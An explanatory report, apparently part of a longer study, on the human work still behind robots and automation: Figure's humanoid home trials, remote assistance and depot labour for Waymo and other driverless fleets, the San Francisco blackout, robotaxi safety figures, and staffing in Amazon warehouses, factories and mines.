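Figure ran the most informative 2026 test of robots in homes they had never entered. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, gives the rules and the counts. Figure took its humanoid to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, collected no training data there, and used toys, towels and bedding that had not appeared in the robot's training for the chores. People scattered the toys and rumpled the beds before the attempts. Partly finished chores earned no credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

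| Chore | What counted as success | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

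"Pretraining" here means learning from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human activity, before learning the chores. Figure kept everything else the same, so the comparison is good evidence that the recordings made the difference. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places.

Tidying had the lowest score, but the robot handled individual toys fairly reliably. If failures were independent, a robot that clears 14 toys 40% of the time would get each toy right about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for each towel. Tidying scored lower than the towel task because it gave the robot more chances to fail.

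Much of the human work behind this result happened long before the robot reached the homes. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that more than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, adding about 35 minutes of recorded experience every second. That comes to nearly four hours per person per week. These contributors can't see or stop the robot, but for now the company needs their recordings to improve it.

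Robots do better on simple, repeated jobs. Generalist, another American start-up, reports that with about one hour of robot data for each task, its GEN-1 model succeeds 99% of the time on tasks where earlier models managed 64%. The model was also trained on half a million hours of general data, according to The Robot Report. Generalist accepts that some jobs need a success rate above 99%.

Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for that project, advertises more than 1,800 block stackings and more than 200 box foldings without intervention in a demonstration. If those were all the attempts, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.17% for stacking and 1.5% for folding. If the company picked its best run, the true rates could be higher.

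Generalist's newer model, GEN-1.5, can try a task without retraining after a single demonstration, which a person can give using handheld grippers. IoT Tech News reports an average success rate of 59% over ten tasks. That is too low for most paid work, but workers who could teach a robot a new job by showing it once would not have to wait for it to be retrained.

Skills can also transfer from one robot to another. Ai and colleagues had a robot fold T-shirts, though nobody had trained it to fold laundry. It did as well as expert teleoperators did on their first attempts with the same robot.

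Long jobs are harder for robots than a series of short ones. Repairing a pump or wiring a room can take hours, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. A packing shift repeats the same few minutes of work, so a bad parcel doesn't spoil the next. In a long job, the robot also has to keep track of what it has already done, because the latest camera image won't show, for example, whether the soup has salt in it. Physical Intelligence added short-term and long-term memory to its models in March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes.

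There is less evidence on touch. Figure 03, the humanoid in the home test, has fingertip sensors that can detect a force as small as the weight of three grams, according to Fox. The home test didn't compare the robot with and without these sensors, so it doesn't show how much they help. Amin and colleagues' robot, which sensed only through cameras and joint positions, used two pincers to press ground coffee into the filter and lock the filter into the machine. Robots can therefore do at least some jobs without a sense of touch, even when people do those jobs partly by feel.

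### What humanoids cost and how long they run

Nobody seems to have a firm count of humanoid robots. Cotra gives a range of thousands to tens of thousands, while more than 600,000 industrial robots were installed in 2025 alone. Salvador reports that 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first American deliveries due in 2026. The monthly payments would reach the purchase price after about 40 months. NEO has only basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder chores. Any cost comparison with a human cleaner should include that expert, whoever pays for it.

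Figure 03 weighs 61 kg, carries up to 20 kg and runs for five hours on a charge, according to Fox. It would therefore need at least one recharge or a second robot to cover an eight-hour shift.

Data on how often robots need repair is much harder to find for humanoids than for industrial arms. Elite Robots claims its arms average 100,000 hours between failures, or over 11 years of continuous running. That is an average across a fleet, so any one arm may fail sooner. At that rate, a factory running 100 arms day and night should expect a breakdown about every six weeks. The closest data for a humanoid comes from a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory, where Figure's previous model worked about 1,250 hours, but that total doesn't show how often someone had to fix the robots. Figure has since scrapped most of them, so nobody can now measure how long those would have lasted.

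### Brains, hands or repairs?

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids aren't more useful. Cotra leans towards thinking that their intelligence limits them more than their bodies do, as she thinks it did for driverless cars. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence agree in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, though their company sells robot intelligence and so has a commercial interest in that view.

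Lee emphasizes the body more. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely in many directions, and picking something up without crushing it takes just the right force. He is at least as concerned about endurance. He imagines a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Figure 03's five-hour battery already lasts longer than that, but the repair problem remains open.

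According to Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's conversation, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots lack even the sensors to record the touch sensations that guide a skilled hand. If he is right, this also limits training, because a teleoperator who can't feel an object can't demonstrate how to handle it by feel. Collier also gives the counterargument that driverless cars make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding radar and laser sensors, so a robot hand might likewise combine pressure sensors with other kinds.

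One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its software or its hardware is to have a skilled person steer it through the same cameras. If the person succeeds where the software fails, the software is the limit; if the person fails too, the problem is more likely to be the hands, sensors or controls. Recent results generally favour Cotra's view for light work. Remote staff at Weave and Ultra use the existing robots to finish jobs that the software can't. Figure raised its success rate from 8% to 56% on one robot body by changing only the training. It would be useful to know how many of the other 183 attempts a teleoperator could have completed.

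The espresso robot counts against a strong version of Brooks's view, but its tools were rigid and visible to its cameras. A better test would be a job where the hand hides the object, such as pushing a plug into a socket behind a cabinet. If robots succeed with their touch sensors on and fail with them off, and extra camera training doesn't make up for the missing touch data, Brooks is right about that kind of work. Varga and Haidegger's small study gives his view some support, since force feedback generally helped their experienced operators.

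Tests that last a few hours can't settle Lee's point about durability. That would take repair logs, spare-part prices and data on whether customers order again. If Lee is right, companies will keep buying fixed arms and paying people to bring them parts, even when humanoids pass nearly every test of skill. Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. Durability matters more to his argument than dexterity, because he thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs.

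Which jobs last depends partly on whether robots are limited by their software or their hardware. Better software can remove the need for a remote helper to rescue a stuck robot. If an elbow motor wears out, someone nearby has to replace it, unless another robot can do the repair.

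## What do people still do for driverless cars and trucks?

A driverless taxi carries passengers with no employee on board, so software or people elsewhere have to do everything a taxi driver used to do. Besides steering, a driver cleans the back seat, reassures nervous passengers, talks to the police after a crash and makes way for ambulances. Much of the public evidence on who now does this work comes from letters that seven companies, including Aurora (2026), Tesla and Waymo, sent to US Senator Edward Markey after he began investigating remote assistance in February 2026.

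### The people behind one car

Service workers at Waymo's depots prepare the cars for passengers, mechanics repair them and electricians maintain the chargers. Waymo told Markey that these local workers far outnumber its remote assistants. Some of the depot staff work for contractors. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed one who had found human faeces in the back of a car. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet*, points out that there is no driver to deter such behaviour, so removing the driver has created some of this cleaning work.

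The simplest job for a remote assistant is to check whether a car is empty or clean. If something interrupts a trip, a rider support team calls the passenger. After a collision, the Event Response Team, a group of senior remote staff, takes over. They deal with the police, collect data for regulators and arrange a tow. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a Waymo car hit a student crossing a street in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan then phoned 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

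| Who | When the car needs them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Depot staff | Between trips, or after a mess or a fault | Clean it, repair it or keep it parked |
| Remote assistance agent | When it sends a request | Answer a question or suggest a path |
| Event Response Team | After a collision or in an emergency | Talk to police, arrange a tow and, in rare cases, prompt the car to creep forward |
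| Rider support | When a trip stops or a passenger calls | Talk to the passenger |
| Retrieval or tow crew | When advice hasn't got it moving | Drive or tow it away |
| Police and firefighters | When it blocks them | Signal to it, speak to the company or drive it themselves |

If the software won't move the car, in nearly every case somebody has to go to it.

### How a request for help works

Waymo's software can send a request even when the car could confidently carry on, as an extra check. The exchange goes like this:

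1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and the software sends a request.
2. A central system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene, then answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The software compares the advice with what the car's sensors now show, and uses, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and may get a different car next.

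Waymo says an exchange between a car and a remote worker takes seconds on average, and that the software usually resolves the problem before the worker answers. In one Waymo video, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path.

The remote person's role is slightly different at other companies. May Mobility's agents approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, so they are in the loop for those manoeuvres. A Motional car stops and sends a plan to an agent, who approves or replaces it. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet and can see what a car's software intends to do, but give guidance only on request.

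Tesla is the only one of the seven whose operators can also drive the cars. They can move a car a short distance, restart its systems or change its destination. As a last resort, they can take direct control once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or a first responder. Waymo has a much narrower tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A member of its Event Response Team can prompt the car to roll onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, staff had used this tool only in training.

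Low speed limits make sense for teleoperation because the remote driver sees everything late. In 300 milliseconds a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph but 4.7 metres at 35 mph, and the driver's commands then take time to reach the car. Delay matters less when a person only advises the software, which keeps braking and steering while it waits. Remote driving is also a security risk. Aurora says it built its trucks so that nobody, employee or intruder, can steer or brake them remotely.

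### What the companies would not disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles needed remote help, per mile or per trip, and how often that help changed what the vehicle did. All seven refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). May Mobility said its rate was changing too fast to be meaningful and that companies' figures weren't comparable. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little because the software resolves most of them without help.

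Waymo has a point about raw request counts, since a cautious car that requests confirmation at every odd junction may depend on people less than one that requests help only when it is stuck. But the companies could have reported how many times a vehicle waited for an answer, and none of them gave that figure either.

Motional came closest to giving a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions involved steering around unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. These shares show that its software has improved at that task relative to others, but not how many sessions remain, since the total could have risen.

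The companies were more open about transmission delays, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Waymo's delay was typically 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Markey's office criticises Waymo for using overseas staff, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex work for its American team.

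How well agents judge what they see probably matters more than the extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines. An agent who needs several seconds to understand a scene adds far more delay than the network does. A case in Texas shows how an agent's judgment can go wrong.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

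Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks this case casts doubt on that. The office also says the agent might have had no US licence or seen an outdated picture. Neither explanation looks strong, since the agent was in Michigan and the bus was standing still with its signals on. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the agent may have misread the scene.

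The case exposes a gap in the safeguard. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist if its sensors detect the cyclist. When the software asks a person for help because it can't classify what the sensors show, it has much less to check the answer against. Here the car had correctly stopped on its own, and the person's answer set it moving again. Better software might have rejected that answer. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars for a software update in December 2025, while regulators were examining similar incidents. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that another Waymo passed a school bus in the city on 25 March.

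Markey's office (2026) promised a bill that would set standards for delays, qualifications and the location of remote staff, and require companies to report on their use.

### How often could people be helping?

Waymo won't publish how often its cars send requests to human agents, but its staffing limits how often they can. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, and its 3,000 cars drove a little over four million miles a week. That is 11,760 agent-hours a week, or one for about every 340 miles driven. If each request took 30 seconds, an agent could handle 120 an hour, so there could be at most one request every 2.8 miles.

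The real rate must be lower, because agents who were busy every second couldn't answer new requests within seconds, and some of the 70 were dealing with collisions. If the agents spent half their time on requests, the rate would be one every 5.7 miles. The limit doesn't cover requests that the software withdraws before anybody looks at them, since those take up no agent time.

The same arithmetic gives about 34 rides per agent-hour. Agents can therefore give each ride at most 1 minute 46 seconds of attention on average, including the empty driving before and after it, while a taxi driver has to attend to the whole journey. Even without the number Markey wanted, the staffing figures rule out people secretly driving the cars.

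California's data give a minimum for how often driverless cars need human help. In 2024, after driverless cars had blocked traffic and emergency crews, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, began to require reports of "stoppage events" in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A stoppage event is a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California over 33.3 million miles from July to September 2026, or one every 206 miles and about four per 100 rides.

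Those stops are probably the ones that meet the two-minute definition, so quick exchanges would be missing. People would then help Waymo cars somewhere between once every three miles and once every 200 miles. The lower rate alone can't account for the workforce. It comes to 73 stops an hour across California, which would keep six agents busy on average if each stop took five minutes of an agent's time. Most of the other agents must be answering shorter requests, serving other states or waiting for a surge.

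Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that it expected them to keep falling. In California, the rate of long stops was flat, at 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Two quarters is too short a period to rule out a long-term decline, and shorter requests may have become rarer. But mileage rose 18% in the third quarter, so the number of long stops rose too.

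Disengagement figures can make the cars look far more independent, because they don't count the times a car waits for advice and then drives on. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* puts Waymo's 2025 testing in California at nearly 20,000 miles per disengagement, almost 100 times the distance between long remote-assistance stops.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, adds up city figures and gets at least 3,800 cars in September. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gives roughly 4,000 in October and relays a report that Waymo wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. At February's ratio of agents to cars, 4,000 cars would need 93 agents on duty, 8,000 would need 187 and 20,000 would need 467. To run 20,000 cars with February's 70 agents, Waymo would have to cut the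 agent time each car needs by 85%.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. At some dark lights, it also sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that the car should proceed, and the car waits for the answer. On a normal day, the wait lasts a few seconds.

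In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on emergency, fire and transit records. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
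| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own sites have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of their units |
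| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo cautions that not all of them involved dark traffic lights, and that some may have been ordinary traffic delays. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes staff were too busy to record many others. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

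In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith quotes Waymo's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" of requests caused the backlog. That number of crossings doesn't obviously exceed what the staff could handle. Even if 7,000 crossings had each taken 30 seconds of an agent's time, the total would be about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. But the agents had other cities to serve, and Waymo hasn't said how many were on duty that evening or how many could answer this type of question.

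Smith suggests why delays could grow faster than the number of requests. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make a backlog grow faster and faster. Stopped cars also blocked one another, so an agent could answer the car at the back of a line without freeing it, and when each car is treated separately, nobody is responsible for clearing the front one first. Agents may also have given advice that the cars' software rejected. Smith calls all this speculation, but given the rough capacity figures, a shortage of agents alone does not seem to fully explain the delays.

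The blackout also weakens the claim that remote assistants only advise, since agents were in the loop whenever a car waited at a junction for their answer. The industry's "level 4" label is for cars that can reach a safe state without a person. Smith argued before the blackout that a car arguably doesn't qualify if it pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver would not.

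City dispatchers also had difficulty reaching Waymo. They made 31 calls to its first-responder hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly, as he had in June 2025 after a similar failure.

More than 96% of the long stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be the number of stops. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records show at least four.

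Moving a driverless car takes firefighters away from the emergency. They begin with hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker. If the remote agent can't reposition the car, the company may release it for a firefighter to drive. In earlier comments, SFMTA complained that crews have to do this while guarding against the chance that the car hasn't recognised their order to stop. Firefighters can drive a Waymo because it has a steering wheel and pedals, but Zoox's robotaxi has neither. A federal proposal on brake pedals could make such designs more common.

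Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there context so that they send fewer requests. At a hearing in March, the company said it had given hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. It also agreed with the city that it relied too much on first responders, but wouldn't say when it would have more capacity.

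The main remedy therefore reduces the need for people during a blackout, and should work well if somebody marks the right area early enough. Other mass disruptions will need their own fixes. Waymo cars caused gridlock in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, and according to Reist, Mayor Daniel Lurie then petitioned members of Congress for regulation. As a more general precaution, Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service when the staff have too much to do. This limits the queue for remote help whatever the cause, if the cars can still get off the road.

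### Driverless trucks

Remote assistants in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh support Aurora's driverless trucks. A truck requests help when it encounters something like an unusual road closure, and the assistant offers information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Aurora requires only a basic driving licence for this job, and some of the assistants used to drive its trucks professionally.

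The service runs day and night, so the assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. That averages 42 hours, so Aurora needs four people for each desk. Its letter doesn't give the number of desks, trucks or requests, so no one can calculate a limit like the one for Waymo.

Driverless trucks don't need some of the workers that robotaxis do, because they carry no passengers who might soil the cabin, press the help button or leave a door open. Most of a motorway journey also has fewer odd situations per mile than a city street, so a truck may need less advice from people.

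Physical help is harder to organise. Aurora's assistants can't move a truck even at walking pace, so if its software won't drive it away, someone has to go to it. One retrieval crew in a city may be minutes from hundreds of cars, but on a long freight route the nearest technician could be an hour or more away, and a heavy lorry needs a bigger tow truck. The number of people needed for this work therefore depends on distances as well as on how often things break, as in the example of the 200 sites with jammed grippers. Aurora is helping a Dallas workforce group train people in diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair.

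### Is it safer without a driver?

The case for removing drivers is that they cause crashes when they are drunk, tired or distracted. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Keeping a safety driver at the wheel to watch the automation doesn't guarantee safety either. An Uber test car with one on board killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) gives its results up to December 2025:

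| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 92% fewer |
| Airbag deployed | 83% fewer |
| Any injury | 82% fewer |

A forum post, *Autonomous driving safety* (2026), relays a newer update covering 220 million miles to March 2026, with the same 82% reduction in injuries. In California, Hubbard found 201 collisions of any kind in the third quarter of 2026, or six per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. Many crashes are also not the Waymo's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed serious cases individually and found 12 in which somebody ran into a moving Waymo and four in which fault was mixed or unclear.

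These differences are so large that only a very bad comparison could produce them by accident. But the figure for serious injuries is less precise than it looks. Waymo estimates that its cars, at four million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. That implies that human drivers would have had about 40 such crashes over 170 million miles, while Waymo had about three. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 78% to 98%.

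Deaths are even rarer. At the national average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, 220 million miles of human driving would have led to two or three deaths, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Empty cars probably explain only a small part of Waymo's lower injury rate. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no passenger, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, so Waymo's injury rate should be lower even if its cars crash just as often. But an airbag can go off in an empty car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is almost the same as its reduction in injuries.

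Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, and it stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. It tries to match its human benchmark to the places its cars go, but it does the matching itself. The results come from cars supported by a remote assistance service, mechanics and an emergency team. They support removing the driver from the car, but they can't show how safe the cars would be without the other people.

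Crash rates don't include harm that happens without a collision. For example, a Waymo blocked an ambulance in San Francisco without hitting anything, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

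## What do people still do in automated warehouses, factories, mines and ports?

The owner of a warehouse or a mine can arrange the site to suit its machines, whereas robotaxis have to cope with whatever they meet on city streets. A warehouse can fence off its robot arms, and a mine can keep private cars off its roads. This control is a reason to expect these sites to need very few people, and companies call some of them fully automated.

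Amazon is the best-documented case because its engineers publish results and reporters have obtained some of its internal plans. The company has more than a million robots and 1.5 million workers, according to *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026).

### Amazon's most automated warehouse

Amazon opened a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024 with about a thousand robots, as the model for about 40 others. A New York Times investigation from October 2025, reposted as *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, found that people there barely touch an item once it is in a package. At an older Amazon warehouse in Mt. Juliet, robot arms lift parcels by suction onto wheeled robots, which take them to the exit docks, where people load them onto lorries (Fortune, 2024).

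Much of the handling that people still do happens before the package is closed. *CARVS* (2026), a paper on routing warehouse robots, explains that products in e-commerce warehouses vary so much in size, shape and packaging that robotic grippers can't handle all of them reliably. People therefore pick and pack the products, while mobile robots carry them in plastic boxes between the shelves and the packing stations.

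The Times saw internal estimates of how automation changes staffing at two sites:

| Site | Items handled | Staff | Human work per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, 2024 | Assumed equal | 25% fewer than without automation | Down 25% |
| Shreveport, 2026 (forecast) | Assumed equal | About 50% fewer than without automation | Down about 50% |
| Stone Mountain, Georgia, after refitting (forecast) | 10% more | Up to 1,200 fewer, from 4,000 | Down by up to 36% |

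Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one group's view, and that Stone Mountain's final headcount could change. Outsiders also can't check the Shreveport figures, because they compare a real warehouse with a hypothetical one. The number of employees gives only a rough indication. Chain Store Age's *Amazon opens next-gen fulfillment center featuring robotics, AI* reported that Shreveport would employ 2,500 people once it was fully running, but a year later the Times put the number at 2,000. The site may have needed fewer people than planned, or it may not yet have been fully staffed.

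More than 160 of those 2,000 employees are robotics technicians. If they each work 40 hours a week, spread evenly over day and night, about 38 are on duty at a time, or one for every 26 robots. Waymo's remote agents, who don't have to walk to the cars, number one for about every 43 cars.

If the 25% reduction in staff still applied, Shreveport would need about 2,670 people without automation. Automation would then have removed roughly 830 other positions and created 160 for technicians, or about five removed for each one created. The technicians earn at least $24.45 an hour, compared with a starting wage of $19.50 for most of the staff.

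Fortune (2025) asked Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon's robotics division, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might need fewer in future. Brady said it could have a thousand or more, because robots let a warehouse process more orders, and more orders bring more errors for people to fix. That is possible, but it requires a lot of growth. Under the Stone Mountain forecast, each remaining employee would handle 57% more items, so the warehouse would need to handle 57% more in total to keep all 4,000 people busy, but Amazon forecast an increase of 10%.

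Amazon has told its board that it hopes to avoid adding to its American workforce while selling twice as many products by 2033. That would halve the human work per product while the number of jobs stayed the same, much as in the earlier example of the delivery company.

Business Insider visited an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, and found hundreds of robots carrying goods, sorting packages and moving carts, while staff had taken on more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting (summarised in Stenlund, 2026, *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*). IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that Mohammed Khan, a senior manager, couldn't predict whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own.

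The number of employees per robot is a poor measure of how automated a warehouse is. Amazon's Shreveport warehouse was the company's most advanced, yet it has two employees per robot, compared with about one and a half across Amazon as a whole. The company-wide robot count includes many simple machines that only move shelves, and the workforce includes people outside warehouses.

### A robot that fills shelves

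Amazon's Vulcan robots use touch sensing to pick items from crowded fabric shelves and to put new stock onto them. Amazon says that the picking version can handle about three quarters of its products, and can recognise an item it can't move and ask a person to take over. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe the version that fills shelves, a task that Amazon's workers did by hand more than 14 billion times a year. It works like this:

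1. A person takes products out of plastic boxes, removes any that are damaged or past their date or that the robot can't accept, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor one at a time.
2. The conveyor feeds three robots. Each has a wall with 32 slots where products wait.
3. A mobile robot brings a tall set of shelves, and cameras estimate how much space the robot could make in each compartment.
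4. The software matches a waiting product to a compartment. One machine turns the product the right way round, and another pulls aside the elastic bands across the compartment.
5. The robot arm pushes the contents aside with a thin metal plank and feeds in the new product from small conveyor belts in its gripper.
6. If the product won't fit, the robot takes it back to the wall to try again later.

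In March 2025, each robot stored 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts:

| Result | Attempts | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Stored correctly | 85,859 | Nothing |
| Did not fit, but stayed in the gripper | 9,311 | The machine returns it to the wall |
| An item fell on the floor | 3,767 | Somebody picks it up |
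| An item was damaged | 244 | Somebody removes or replaces it |
| Another fault, such as an item sticking out | 819 | Somebody may have to put it right |

About two thirds of the failures therefore only cause delays. The dropped items matter more for staffing. A robot that succeeds 224 times an hour makes about 261 attempts and drops about ten items, so three robots drop about 30 items an hour. If each takes a person a minute to deal with, the drops take up half of one person's time, in addition to the person who feeds the conveyor.

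One and a half people would then store 672 items an hour, or 448 each, 84% more than one person stores by hand. But Hudson and colleagues designed the robot for only 80% of the items in the warehouse. If people do the other 20% at their usual speed, storing 1,000 items takes about 2.6 hours of human work instead of 4.1, a saving of 37%. This estimate leaves out repairs, jams and the observers who checked the attempts, so the real saving would be smaller.

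Amazon keeps a person at the start of the process because people can inspect a product and sort out problems while they handle it. A robot may run for more than 20 hours a day, but it would stop within minutes if that person left. At its usual rate, it would empty a full wall of 32 items in just under nine minutes, and it would probably slow down sooner as it had fewer products to choose from.

Robots also change the work of the people beside them. The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* reports that Amazon's Vulcan robot would work mainly on the highest and lowest shelves, which might mean fewer jobs filling shelves but more in maintenance. Hudson and colleagues estimate that people would work 4.5% faster if robots filled all the top rows, because nobody would need a stepladder.

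### Factories with the lights off

A factory usually makes a limited range of products, so its robots face less variety than Amazon's, but soft objects are still difficult to handle. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a trial in which a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model had to pack bags one at a time from a pile of 30. Common failures included grabbing several bags and dropping one outside the box, or leaving a bag sticking out. The robot sometimes tried to correct a mistake and still failed.

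The testers gave the robot up to a minute for each bag, then removed the bag whether or not the robot had succeeded. This is a fair way to test single attempts, but on a working line somebody would have to remove the bags, and an unnoticed bag sticking out of a box could jam the next machine.

In Figure's trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot only placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for conventional robots to weld. The factory had already automated the welding, so the humanoid did the work of the person who loads the machine. It ran for 1,250 hours over ten months, less than one full-time employee would work in that period, so the trial can't have replaced many people.

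Some manufacturers say their factories need nobody on the production floor. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi presents its phone factory in Beijing as able to run around the clock without lights, and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has reportedly run production lines unattended for weeks at a time since the early 2000s. These claims are about how long production can run unattended. If a factory can run in the dark, nobody has to see inside during normal production, but people may still turn on the lights to deliver parts and to clean and repair the machines.

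A dark production line could make one phone model for months with nobody inside, then need a large team for a week to fit new tools and adjust the robots for the next model. To prove full automation, a company would therefore have to publish the hours worked by everyone at the site, including contractors, over a whole product cycle. Job advertisements for maintenance technicians would be good evidence against the strongest claims of full automation.

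Amazon is planning something similar for its delivery stations, the depots where it sorts packages for final delivery. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) reports on a leaked plan called Project Tetromino, which could use technology from the start-up Boxbot, whose storage trays put packages in the right order for loading a vehicle. Such a station could process packages about 2.5 times as fast as existing ones, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Envisions Next-Generation Automated Stations to Process Packages 2.5 Times Faster* (2026). But a jam that stopped the whole station would hold up 2.5 times as many packages per minute, so Amazon would have more reason to keep a repair crew nearby.

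### Mines and container terminals

The mining company Rio Tinto began using driverless haul trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia in 2008. The trucks carry ore and waste rock, and staff supervise them from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People typically still operate the diggers that load the trucks, and others look after the roads, change tyres and make repairs.

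A city control centre like this can need far fewer people than the mine employed as drivers. Suppose a mine runs 50 trucks day and night and employs four drivers for each truck, or 200 in total. If one controller can supervise 25 trucks, the mine needs two controllers on duty at all times, which takes about eight people. That is 4% of the original number, so 192 driving jobs disappear. The mine may need more technicians, but not necessarily enough to make up for those losses.

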